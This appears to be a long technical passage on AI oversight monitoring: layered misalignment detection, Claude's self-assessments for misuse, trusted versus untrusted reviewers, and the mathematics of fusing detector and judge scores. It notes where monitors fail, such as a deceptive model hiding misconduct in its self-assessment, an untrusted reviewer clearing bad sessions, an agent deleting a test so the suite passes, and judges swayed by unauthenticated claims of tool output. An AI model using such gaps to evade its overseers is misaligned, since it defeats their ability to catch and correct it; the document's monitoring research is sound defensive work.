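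By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the internal system had four automated layers, numbered from zero:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

People then respond. The aim is to let them intervene before an incident escalates. A review at the end of a session is too late for that if the damage happens in the middle.

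Each layer seems to involve more work per case than the one before. A reviewer judges the record it receives, whereas an agent can presumably look for more evidence, such as the file that a command changed. That would be far too much work for every session but reasonable for a few hundred.

However, each added layer can miss bad cases. If each of the four layers passes on 90% of the bad cases it receives, and receives only what the previous layer passed on, people see $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the bad cases. At 95% per layer, they see 81%. Early layers should therefore have a low threshold for passing cases on. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and also audits current internal traffic. Such an audit can reveal what the probes miss if it includes sessions the probes cleared.

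### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

There is less reason to use a capable model's judgment sparingly if it takes almost as little compute as a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has come close to this by having Claude assess each of its own conversations. After Claude responds, the system appends a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then writes a brief assessment of whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation.

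This adds little computation because of the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. Claude only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens, whereas a separate judge would have to process the whole conversation again. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the added computation at less than 2%.

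At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted as a classifier, flagged as potentially harmful. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger model, so the detection rate for real misuse could be lower. For example, if the stronger classifier catches 80% of misuse and Claude catches none of the misuse that the classifier misses, Claude would catch about 62%.

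Anthropic trained Claude for this using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the teacher. According to 凤凰网, Claude first learned to imitate the teacher's assessments, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for matching the teacher on points such as the type of harm and the priority score. The researchers also removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data and found that detection in the missing area hardly fell. Most probes do much worse on unfamiliar data, and the result suggests that the assessments draw on Claude's general understanding of harm. However, a model trained this way also misses the kinds of harm that its teacher misses.

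Anthropic doesn't use the assessments to block replies. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups the flags by organisation each night, and that accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. Grouping helps because a 1% false positive rate is high when conversations are judged one at a time. Suppose a harmless account has 50 conversations a day and false flags occur independently. It has about a 40% chance of getting at least one flag, but about one chance in 7,000 of getting five or more. If Claude flags 78% of misuse, an account that misuses it in ten of its 50 conversations will get five or more flags 99% of the time.

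Assuming independence is probably too optimistic here also, because a security company that asks similar legitimate questions all day could get false flags every day. Administrators can name the authorised research in the assessment instruction, so that Claude flags only requests outside it.

Anthropic has used self-assessment since June, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods didn't identify. 凤凰网 reports that it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and that Anthropic sent the evidence to the American clearinghouse for such reports. The method therefore adds to what the probes and classifiers catch, but nobody has a full count of the misuse, so we can't tell how much it misses.

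### Choosing the reviewer

A developer can assign the review to a weaker trusted monitor, a stronger model or the watched model itself. A small model may be easier to trust, but it can understand too little to review well. In Anthropic's tests of self-assessment on four sizes of model, detection at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, according to 凤凰网.

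O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a separate small model is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate with a harmful request. The main model has already accepted the user's framing, and its assessment starts from the same conversation. Anthropic's results suggest that Claude often recognises the harm anyway, but with 78% agreement, the same misunderstanding could still produce both the reply and the assessment in some cases.

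The usefulness of a model's self-assessment depends on whom the overseer is watching. When the concern is misuse by users, the model has no obvious reason to protect them, and self-assessment looks worthwhile. When the concern is the model's own conduct, a model that hides something in its reply could also hide it in its assessment, as 凤凰网 points out. Claude's assessments have recorded some cases in which it exceeded its authority in agent applications. Such an admission is strong evidence, but its absence is weak evidence, because if a deceptive model never reports itself, silence is about equally likely from deceptive and honest models (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

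Using a different strong model as the reviewer removes the direct conflict of interest, but that model may still be too sympathetic to the agent. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model reading the transcripts of OpenAI agents, was too ready to adopt the agent's perspective. METR also warned, in a passage Hall and Thompson quote, that its methods were "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis." Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models judge their own company's models fairly, but the question is still open. Until it is answered, a reviewer from another company seems safer where one is available.

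When developers use more than one reviewer, how they arrange the reviewers matters as much as which ones they choose. Suppose a trusted monitor catches 50% of bad sessions and a stronger but untrusted model catches 80%, with independent errors. If the stronger model reviews only the sessions the trusted monitor flags, and can clear them, the pair catches 40%, or nothing if the stronger model is deceptive and clears everything. If both review every session and either can raise an alarm, they catch 90%, or 50% if the stronger model is deceptive. The second arrangement costs more to run and produces more false alarms. A developer who can't afford it for all traffic could use it for the sessions in which an agent could do the most damage, and let the stronger model clear alarms only where a mistake would be easy to undo.

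## Setting the weights when several scores are combined

If either of two reviewers can raise an alarm, their alarms are treated as equally good evidence, even if one reviewer is wrong far more often. A weighted sum of their scores can account for the difference, but only with well-chosen weights.

### The best rule for independent detectors

*Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives the best weights for detectors that each report only yes or no. It was written with surveillance and communications in mind, but the same mathematics applies to probes and judges.

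Suppose component $i$ flags a share $d_i$ of bad sessions and a share $f_i$ of harmless ones. Suppose also that the components make independent errors, both on bad sessions and on harmless ones. The probability of a whole set of reports is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$S = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \sum_{i\ \text{alarm}} \ln\frac{d_i}{f_i} + \sum_{i\ \text{silent}} \ln\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i}$$

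Here $b$ is the base rate and $S$ is the logarithm of the posterior odds. Each component has one weight for an alarm and another for silence. The system flags a session if $S$ is above a threshold. A threshold of zero gives the fewest errors in total, and a lower one makes sense if misses are worse than false alarms.

In the running example, one session in 1,000 is bad, and the detector catches 90% of bad sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. Suppose a judge catches 80% and flags 5%, so that its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 16. The rule gives these results for a million sessions:

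| Detector | Judge | $S$ | Chance that the session is bad | Number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | −6.9 + 4.5 + 2.8 = 0.4 | 59% | 1,220 |
| Alarm | Silent | −6.9 + 4.5 − 1.6 = −4.0 | 1.9% | 9,670 |
| Silent | Alarm | −6.9 − 2.3 + 2.8 = −6.4 | 0.16% | 49,530 |
| Silent | Silent | −6.9 − 2.3 − 1.6 = −10.8 | 0.002% | 939,580 |

With a threshold of zero, the system flags only the sessions that both components flag. If a miss is 500 times as serious as an unnecessary review, the threshold is $\ln(1/500)$, or −6.2. The system then also flags sessions that only the detector flags, but sessions that only the judge flags score just below the threshold.

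Two yes-or-no components allow only four useful rules: flag a session when both raise an alarm, when either does, when the detector does, or when the judge does. Many different weights therefore produce the same decisions, so fine-tuning them is pointless. The number of possible rules grows quickly with more components. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) gives 168 rules for four components and 7,581 for five, counting only those in which an extra alarm never clears a session.

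The rule also covers the case where the test suite passed after the agent deleted a test. A clean pass is about as likely in such a session as in an honest one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and its weight is about zero. With equal weights, the pass had counted as evidence that nothing was wrong.

A component's weight depends on its error rates, regardless of how much data it produces. Fridman, Weber and colleagues (2015), in *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices*, applied this rule to check whether the person holding a phone was its owner. Four classifiers judged the text 200 people typed, the apps they used, the websites they visited and their locations. The phones recorded about 558 keystrokes an hour and only 3.5 locations, but the location classifier made the fewest errors, and removing it hurt the system's performance most. At the threshold where the system rejected owners as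 often as it accepted strangers, both error rates were 5% after a minute of use and 1% after half an hour.

Fridman and colleagues didn't know the base rate of strangers, so they tried a range of thresholds. This works because the first term of $S$ is the same for every session. A wrong base rate makes the calculated probabilities wrong but doesn't change the ranking of sessions.

### Correlated errors

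The 59% figure depends on the detector and the judge making independent errors. If the judge merely repeats the detector's verdict, its alarm adds no evidence, and a session flagged by both has the same 8% chance of being bad as one flagged by the detector alone.

Most real pairs probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the judge still flags 80% of the bad sessions that the detector flagged, but flags 20% of the detector's false alarms instead of 5%. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the chance that the session is bad is 26%. The judge's overall false positive rate can still be 5%, so testing the judge by itself would not reveal the problem. The overseer has to run the detector and the judge on the same labelled sessions and count the errors they share.

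Correcting the formula for shared errors is difficult. Viswanathan and Varshney describe the general problem of detection with dependent observations as intractable. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the rule by adding a correlation coefficient for every pair of components, every group of three, and so on. When all the coefficients are zero, the extended rule is the same as the original. Ten components require 1,013 coefficients for bad sessions and another 1,013 for harmless ones, and few overseers will have enough labelled bad sessions to estimate the first set.

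*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how much correlation weakens a panel of language-model judges. A standard formula gives the idea. If every pair of $n$ judges has the same correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.3. The best single judge in the study outperformed the whole panel, because a majority vote diluted its verdicts with weaker, redundant ones. Established methods of combining votes did not make up for the correlation. Earlier work had found that a panel of small, diverse models could beat one large judge. The two results are compatible if the earlier panel's members made more varied mistakes.

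### Learning weights from labelled sessions

An engineer can also learn the weights from examples. The usual method is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{bad}) = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the components' scores, and fitting finds the weights that make the known labels most probable. If the scores are 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence, and the errors are independent, the fitted rule will approach Chair and Varshney's rule given enough data. In the example, $w_1$ would be 6.8 and $w_2$ would be 4.3. The value of $w_1$ is the difference between the detector's weights for an alarm and for silence.

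The regression doesn't need independent errors, however, and it avoids counting the same evidence twice even if nobody specifies the overlap. If the judge always gives the same answer as the detector, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The fit may give the detector all 6.8 or give each component 3.4, but either way the session has an 8% chance of being bad when both raise an alarm.

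One weight per component can't capture every kind of dependence. For instance, a judge's alarm might be informative only when the detector raises no alarm. The engineer can add a term for the two alarms occurring together. With two yes-or-no components, this amounts to measuring the share of bad sessions in each row of the table above. Ten components would have 1,024 such rows, and most would contain no bad sessions.

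Like any calibrated score, the fitted probability holds only for the base rate in the labelled set. If half of the labelled sessions were bad, subtracting 6.9 from $w_0$ corrects the probability for a base rate of one bad session in 1,000.

A more serious mistake is to fit the weights on the detector's training sessions. Suppose the detector has partly memorised those sessions, so that it catches 99.9% of the bad ones and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Its silence would get a weight of −6.9 instead of −2.3, and the judge's alarm, at +2.8, could not offset it. The combined system would then override the judge whenever the detector misses something new.

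To avoid this, the engineer can divide the labelled sessions into five parts, train the detector on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every session has a score from a detector that wasn't trained on it. Fridman and colleagues more simply set aside a fifth of their data just to estimate error rates. A prompted judge needs the same precaution if someone revised its prompt after seeing its results on those sessions.

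The weights can be very uncertain because they depend on a few false alarms. In 300 harmless sessions, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about three. A likelihood ratio of 90 estimated from three false alarms has a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 280.

### Learning weights from few labels

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much poor weights can harm results. A language model wrote 100 answers to each question in several tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The system then had to pick a correct answer using scores from 33 language-model judges and reward models (models trained to score answers as people would). The best of these scorers outperformed the worst by up to 37.5 points.

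With all the labels available, learned weights beat a simple average of the scores by about 8 points on average and by 11 at most. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20% on average. That loss is larger than the gain from weighting, so equal weights would apparently have worked better with so few labels.

The researchers' system, Weaver, instead infers each component's accuracy from how often the components agree. A simplified version with three components shows how this is possible. Suppose half the answers are right, each component is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Let $a_i$ be twice component $i$'s accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Let $c_{ij}$ be twice the rate at which components $i$ and $j$ agree, minus 1. Independence implies that $c_{ij} = a_i a_j$, and therefore

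$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

If components 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then $a_1$ is 0.8, which means component 1 is right 90% of the time. This calculation needs no labelled answers. Weaver solves a more general version of this problem for all pairs at once, and uses a few labelled questions to estimate what share of answers are right.

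The same calculation can give very inaccurate estimates if components share their errors. Suppose component 1 is still right 90% of the time, while components 2 and 3 are identical and right 70% of the time. Components 2 and 3 always agree, and each agrees with component 1 on 66% of answers. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for the two copies and 66% for component 1. Two judges built on the same language model could produce a milder form of this error.

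Weaver nevertheless picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for choosing the most common answer and 91.9% for a perfect selector. It first discards the least reliable components, which probably helps. Adding components helped less as their number grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

Results this good seem unlikely to carry over to rare misbehaviour. In the running example, the bad sessions in a million produce about 670 more double alarms than there would be if the detector and judge raised alarms independently. If the judge flags 20% of the detector's false alarms instead of 5%, harmless sessions add another 1,500 double alarms. An estimate based on agreement would then mostly measure the components' shared mistakes. A few hundred labelled sessions, including planted bad ones, would be a safer basis for the weights.

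Weaver also turns every score into a yes-or-no vote. This discards information, and *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chair and Varshney's rule is optimal only for the information that remains in the votes. But votes worked better for Weaver than the other score treatments tested, presumably because many of the scores were poorly calibrated. Adding two components' scores makes sense only if a 0.9 from one means roughly the same thing as a 0.9 from the other. *SWE-RM* (2025), which studies models that score coding agents' work, also finds that calibration and classification accuracy matter in addition to good ranking.

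### A probe and a classifier with nearly equal weights

Anthropic's safeguards against help with weapons use one of the simplest possible combinations. Cunningham and colleagues took the *logit* of each component's score, which is the logarithm of the odds it expresses, and averaged the two:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

Chair and Varshney's rule adds log likelihood ratios, whereas this formula averages log odds. If two independent components each give a session a 90% chance of being bad, and both assume a base rate of one half, the correct combined probability is 98.8%, but the formula gives 90%. Averaging still works here because an equally weighted average ranks cases in the same order as a sum, and the researchers set the threshold by measuring refusals on ordinary conversations. However, a reviewer who read the result as a probability would be misled.

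They tested pairs of components on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. They set each pair's threshold so that the pair refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe combined with a small language-model classifier let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either component alone. Combining the small classifier with an even smaller one helped only modestly and required more computation.

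For each pair, the researchers tried a range of values of $\alpha$ and kept the one that did best on the test set. This inflates the results, but probably not by much, since equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the small classifier. The production system gives the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and computes the combined score only for the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates. The probe's score therefore still affects the result after the classifier has run, unlike in a cascade where the judge's output replaces the detector's.

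A simple model may explain why the exact weight mattered so little. If two components are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them improves the separation between good and bad cases by 41%. Using weights of 0.55 and 0.45 instead reduces that separation by half a percent, and using 0.7 and 0.3 reduces it by about 7%. The weights matter much more when some components are poor, as in Weaver's collection.

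Cunningham and colleagues explain the gain by correlation. The probe's ranking of the attacks resembled the small classifier's less closely than the two classifiers' rankings resembled each other. If two scores have equally large random errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Combining two scores with a correlation of 0.9 reduces the error by less than 3%, while a correlation of 0.5 allows a reduction of 13%. A low correlation can also mean that one component is worse, since random guesses don't correlate with anything. That is unlikely here, because the probe alone stopped nearly as many attacks as the small classifier. The probe and the classifiers learned from similar data, but they plausibly make different mistakes because the probe reads activations and the classifiers read text.

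### Combining tests with a model's judgment

The components differ more sharply in coding. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had an agent write 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified and compared ways of picking one. One method counted how many of another agent's tests each patch passed. The other had a language model read the agent's work and give it a score between 0 and 1.

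| Method of choosing a patch | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Model's score | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Tests and model's score | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The tests and the model had different weaknesses. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the leading correct patches from the leading incorrect ones, so many patches tied. The model could separate tied patches, but it relied heavily on the agent's commentary. When the model was given only the patch, without the agent's record, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one case it accepted an incorrect patch while attending most to passages where the agent said the fix worked.

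The combined score is the number of tests a patch passes plus the model's score. The model's score can't exceed 1, so it can make up for at most one test, and in practice it only breaks ties. The tests therefore dominate, although the formula gives them no explicit weight. The formula also excludes every patch outside the model's top few, however many tests it passes. This protects against bad tests that fail correct patches and pass incorrect ones. Without this exclusion, the system solved 49.8% of the 500 issues, about six fewer than with it. That difference could be chance, but the gain from combining the two methods is much too large to be chance.

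Later work supports the combination. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that simply combining generated tests with rubrics (written grading criteria) can work better than using either alone. *LatentSift* (2026) replaces the model that scores patches in the first stage of an existing hybrid. With 16 patches per issue, the modified hybrid solved more issues than the original for two agents and as many for a third, while using 49% to 62% fewer tokens for checking.

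Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, added checks to a reward model that picks the better of two responses:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}} + \sum_{i \in A} w_i\, a_i$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and each $a_i$ is the result of a check. One check compares the facts claimed in the two responses. The other writes and runs Python code to test requirements such as a maximum length. A language model reads the instruction and chooses the set $A$ of checks to run, which in effect gives the remaining checks a weight of zero.

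The researchers set all the other weights to 1, which gives more influence to scores that vary more. If the reward model's scores for two responses typically differ by 0.1, and failing a check costs a full point, the check will decide almost every comparison. It helps to look at how much each raw score varies before adding them.

The system picked the better response 72.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. When a small Llama model chose which checks to run and did most of the checking, accuracy on one set of factual comparisons was 52.9%. Always running the factual check and leaving out the other one raised it to 73.1%. With GPT-4o mini, the same change raised accuracy by only two points.

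### When the error rates change

Every weight in these systems reflects the data used to set it. Suppose a new kind of traffic raises the detector's false positive rate from 1% to 10%, while its detection rate and the judge's error rates stay the same. The detector's likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9. A session flagged by both the detector and the judge now has about a 13% chance of being bad, but a system using the old weights still reports 59%.

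A tenfold fall in the base rate would have the same effect on a double alarm as the rise in false positives, but would be harder to notice. The rise in false positives increases the share of sessions the detector flags from about 1% to 10%. A fall in the base rate hardly changes that share, because nearly all the flagged sessions were already harmless.

One remedy is to re-estimate the error rates. An engineer can update the false positive rate from the share of live sessions that the detector flags, but the detection rate is harder to measure. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) compares rules for combining reports when the detection rate is unknown. One rule first estimates that rate from the detectors' own reports, while another counts alarms and needs no error rates. Two or three components produce far too few reports on a single session to estimate the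 detection rate, so an overseer would have to pool many sessions.

But pooling gives familiar and new sessions the same estimate. If only a tenth of sessions are new, the detector's average false positive rate is 1.9% and its likelihood ratio is about 47. The system would then give every session with both flags a 43% chance of being bad, which is too low for familiar sessions and much too high for new ones.

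Another remedy is to cap the weights, so that no component can count for more than its testing justifies. A detector that raised no false alarms on 59 harmless test sessions would get an infinite weight from those counts, although its true false positive rate could easily be as high as 5%. Using 5% with a detection rate of 90% limits its likelihood ratio to 18. Abdelkader and colleagues give a formula for unreliable reporting that leads to a similar cap. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a component's reports arrive reversed, for instance because software misreads them, the share of bad sessions that appear as alarms is

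$$q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,d$$

The same formula with $f$ in place of $d$ applies to harmless sessions. Reversing just 1% of reports halves the example detector's likelihood ratio, from 90 to 45, and limits even a perfect component to a ratio of 99. An engineer who suspects that a tool sometimes runs on the wrong file can use this calculation to choose a cap.

The weights can also depend on the input. An engineer might estimate separate error rates for short and long sessions, or for different languages. The table compares the remedies when a tenth of sessions are of the new kind. Each figure is the chance that the system gives a doubly flagged session of being bad:

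| Weights | Familiar session (truth: 59%) | New kind of session (truth: 13%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 59% | 59% |
| Estimated again on all traffic | 43% | 43% |
| Detector's ratio capped at 18 | 22% | 22% |
| Separate for each kind | 59% | 13% |

Separate weights look best in the table, which assumes that the system recognises each kind of session and that someone has measured the error rates for all of them. Confirming a 1% false positive rate takes at least 299 harmless sessions for each kind, so covering five languages and three ranges of length would take at least 4,485. Weaver fitted separate weights for easy and hard questions, but it sorted the questions by the share of generated answers that were correct, which an overseer normally can't know without labels.

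A learned model can choose the weights when there are too many kinds of input to list. *R2V Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a small model works on a task and a router decides when to hand over to a larger one. The designers set the weights in the system's checking component by hand. The component's AUC was 0.86 on programming tasks where it could run the code, but 0.51, about the same as guessing, on terminal tasks where it could only read recorded output. The router therefore combines the component's score with the small model's uncertainty and the context. Such a router also learns from past data, so it can fail on unfamiliar sessions, as the detector can.

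Most overseers could reasonably track each component's flag rate, cap each weight according to how much testing supports it, and use separate weights only for differences that ordinary code can recognise, such as length. If a detector reports that a session is outside its tested range, the system can give that report its own likelihood ratio. If bad and harmless sessions fall outside the range equally often, the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero. If 10% of bad sessions do so but only 2% of harmless ones, the ratio is 5, and the detector's inability to score the session is mild evidence that the session is bad.

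## How a language model weighs tool evidence in its prompt

An engineer who combines scores with a formula can cap or refit the weights. When a tool's report goes into a judge's prompt, the judge's training determines the report's weight, which nobody can look up. Researchers can still estimate it by comparing the probability a model assigns to each answer before and after it reads the report. Kawada and Kellis (2026) did this in more than ten million trials in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*.

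### Beliefs before and after a report

Before a language model reads a tool's report, it already assigns some answers a higher probability than others. Suppose a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. (The sum and the false report come from the study, and the other numbers are invented.) Before the report, the model gives 127 a probability of 0.6 and 137 a probability of 0.1. The calculator is right 90% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to report any of ten values, including 137.

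Bayes' rule works here as it does for alarms. If the answer is 137, the calculator reports 137 with probability 0.9. If the answer is 127, it reports 137 with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds on 137 against 127 rise from 1:6 to 15:1. An ideal reasoner would therefore get this sum wrong too, because a tool that is right 90% of the time should usually outweigh a guess held with 60% confidence.

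For real models, Kawada and Kellis propose a formula with one extra number in it:

$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = (1+a)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

Here $v$ is the answer in the report and $y$ is any other answer. The model's probabilities are $q$ before the report and $p$ after it. The term $\phi$ is the lift that the report gives to $v$. The factor $1+a$ is the *prior weight*, which is the share of its earlier preference between the two answers that the model keeps. An ideal reasoner keeps all of it, so $a = 0$, and the lift is

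$$\phi = \ln\frac{r}{1-r} - \ln \nu(v \mid y)$$

where $r$ is the share of the tool's reports that are right and $\nu(v \mid y)$ is the probability that a wrong report says $v$ when the answer is $y$. For the calculator, that is $\ln 9 + \ln 10$, or 4.5, which is the logarithm of 90.

Now suppose the model has a prior weight of 0.4 and gives the report the same lift. The odds on 137 become $90 \times (1/6)^{0.4}$, or about 44 to 1. The difference between 15 to 1 and 44 to 1 is deference, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies in models that audit code.

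A low prior weight distorts the result more when the earlier belief was strong, as it usually should be in oversight, because bad sessions are rare. In the running example, one session in 1,000 is bad and an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90, so a flagged session has an 8% chance of being bad. A judge that had the correct base rate but a prior weight of 0.4 would put the odds at $90 \times (1/999)^{0.4}$, or about 5.7 to 1, and the chance at 85%. Nobody seems to have measured prior weights for verdicts on agents' sessions, so the 85% only illustrates how large the error could be when a judge has the correct base rate but gives it too little weight.

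### What the experiments measured

The study used twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. The problems covered arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logic, physics, DNA sequences, quantum systems and genetics. In three separate tasks, the model solved each problem alone, judged a proposed answer, and solved the problem again with a proposed answer in the prompt. That answer appeared either as a tool's output or in a user's message, such as "my calculator showed 137". Before showing the model a candidate answer, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to it.

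On arithmetic, the nine models tested had prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65. In every model, the weight was lower for tool output than for a user's message. Gemma-4-E4B's weight was 0.00 with tool output, so its earlier preference between the answers had no effect on its later preference.

The lift was also large, ranging from 7 to 36 across models. A lift of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, which would be reasonable for a tool that is right 99% of the time and has 11 equally likely wrong answers. A lift of 36 multiplies them by more than $10^{15}$, and no real tool is accurate enough to justify that.

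A prior weight below 1 can be reasonable, however. Bayes' rule gives good results only if the prior probabilities are reliable, and the models' priors often weren't. On at least 77% of the problems used for this comparison, each model had given its most common wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Raising probabilities to a power below 1 and rescaling them is a standard correction for overconfidence, and a low prior weight does the same thing. But the models discount their priors whether or not they are overconfident about the problem at hand.

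Changing "I believe the answer is 137" to "my calculator showed 137" also made all nine models accept wrong answers more often, typically by about 18 percentage points. The name of the tool made little difference. The models were responding to a claim about the source, which anyone who can write to the prompt can make. Kawada and Kellis therefore recommend that systems authenticate a tool's output outside the text the model reads.

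### Errors that the model already favours

To find each model's typical errors, the researchers sampled 48 answers to every problem and took the most common wrong one. They then compared how often the model accepted that answer with how often it accepted other wrong answers of similar size. The table shows five of the nine models:

| Model | Prior weight (user's message) | Prior weight (tool output) | Accepted its own typical error | Accepted a similar wrong answer |
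|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 94% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 99% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 94% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 65% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 97% | 66% |

Gemma-4-31B rejected 94% of random false tool reports, but it was ten times as likely to accept a false report when the error was of a kind it makes itself. Testing with random errors alone would therefore overstate how well it resists bad tools. A useful test also has to include the judge's own typical mistakes, which a developer can collect by running the judge on the same cases without the tool.

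An ideal reasoner would also be easier to convince of an answer it half believed. The danger comes from pairing a judge with a tool that makes the same errors, such as a fact checker built on the same language model. The judge is most likely to accept the tool's errors when it shares them.

Judges often read several reports. The formula applies at each one, so when the model reads the second report, it discounts the first along with its own earlier beliefs. Suppose two calculators of equal quality disagree, one reporting 137 and the other 127. By Bayes' rule, the reports cancel and the odds return to 6 to 1 for 127, whichever came first. With a prior weight of 0.4, the model instead favours 127 by 20 to 1 if the 127 report comes second, and 137 by 11 to 1 if the 137 report does. In the arithmetic experiments, later messages counted for more, but by less than the formula predicts. A second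 message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and the models largely discounted exact repeats, which is sensible.

### Help on hard problems and harm on easy ones

The same report can help a model on a problem it would otherwise fail and hurt it on one it would otherwise solve. In one experiment, models saw a report whose answer was too high by one. On problems they almost never solved alone, the report raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, because it also made nearby answers more likely, including the right one. On problems they solved 76% of the time alone, it cut their success rate to 22%, and on problems they always solved alone, to 41%.

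Let $G$ be the model's accuracy alone, $P^+$ its accuracy with a correct report and $P^-$ its accuracy with a wrong one. A tool that is right with probability $r$ gives an accuracy of $rP^+ + (1-r)P^-$. When a correct report leads to more right answers than a wrong one, the tool helps if

$$r > \frac{G - P^-}{P^+ - P^-}$$

With $G$ at 76%, $P^-$ at 22%, and an invented $P^+$ of 95%, the tool has to be right more than 74% of the time to help. On the hardest problems the threshold is negative, so even a tool that was always wrong in this way would help. On problems that the model always solves alone, no tool can help and an unreliable one does harm. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) similarly distinguishes a faulty tool that still helps, but less, from one that leaves the agent worse off than having no tool.

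Ideally, a system would consult a tool only when the judge needs it, but always consulting it may lower accuracy only modestly. Kawada and Kellis calculated the results for a tool that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are all near misses. Always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points compared with consulting it only when it would help, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

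The calculation probably overstates how useful tools are for oversight. A wrong number can still point towards the truth if it is close, but a false report that a session is harmless gives no such help. The threshold also depends on the judge. If a developer replaces the judge with a stronger one, $G$ rises, and the same tool can go from helping to doing harm.

### Rejecting an answer and then giving it

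The largest failures came from logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists clauses such as "not x2, or not x4, or x8", and a solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such an assignment is hard, but checking one only requires reading each clause. The clause above fails if x2 and x4 are true and x8 is false.

Kawada and Kellis asked twelve models to check assignments that broke at least one clause, with room to show their working. Eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of the assignments, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When an assignment that a model had rejected appeared in the prompt as a proposed solution, the models gave it as their own answer in 93–100% of trials. Qwen3-32B gave every invalid assignment in the sample as its answer, even though it had rejected all of them when asked to check.

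Most of the models probably never checked their answers while solving, so the results don't show that they knowingly gave wrong ones. The checking prompt allowed up to 4,096 tokens, while the solving prompt told the models to give the answer with no working, and the researchers had switched off the models' thinking mode. When the checking task also required a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance on a score that weighted valid and invalid assignments equally. The models did have some information, since eleven of them did better than chance at judging single clauses.

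The models also had few good alternatives to accepting the proposed assignment. Ministral-3B could solve only 2.6% of the puzzles alone, and the instructions required a complete assignment, so a model that rejected the proposed one had to guess another. *Don't Blindly Trust It* raises the same issue for agents, which need something useful to do after they reject a tool's result. A judge in an oversight system should be able to answer that the evidence is unreliable and that a person needs to review the case.

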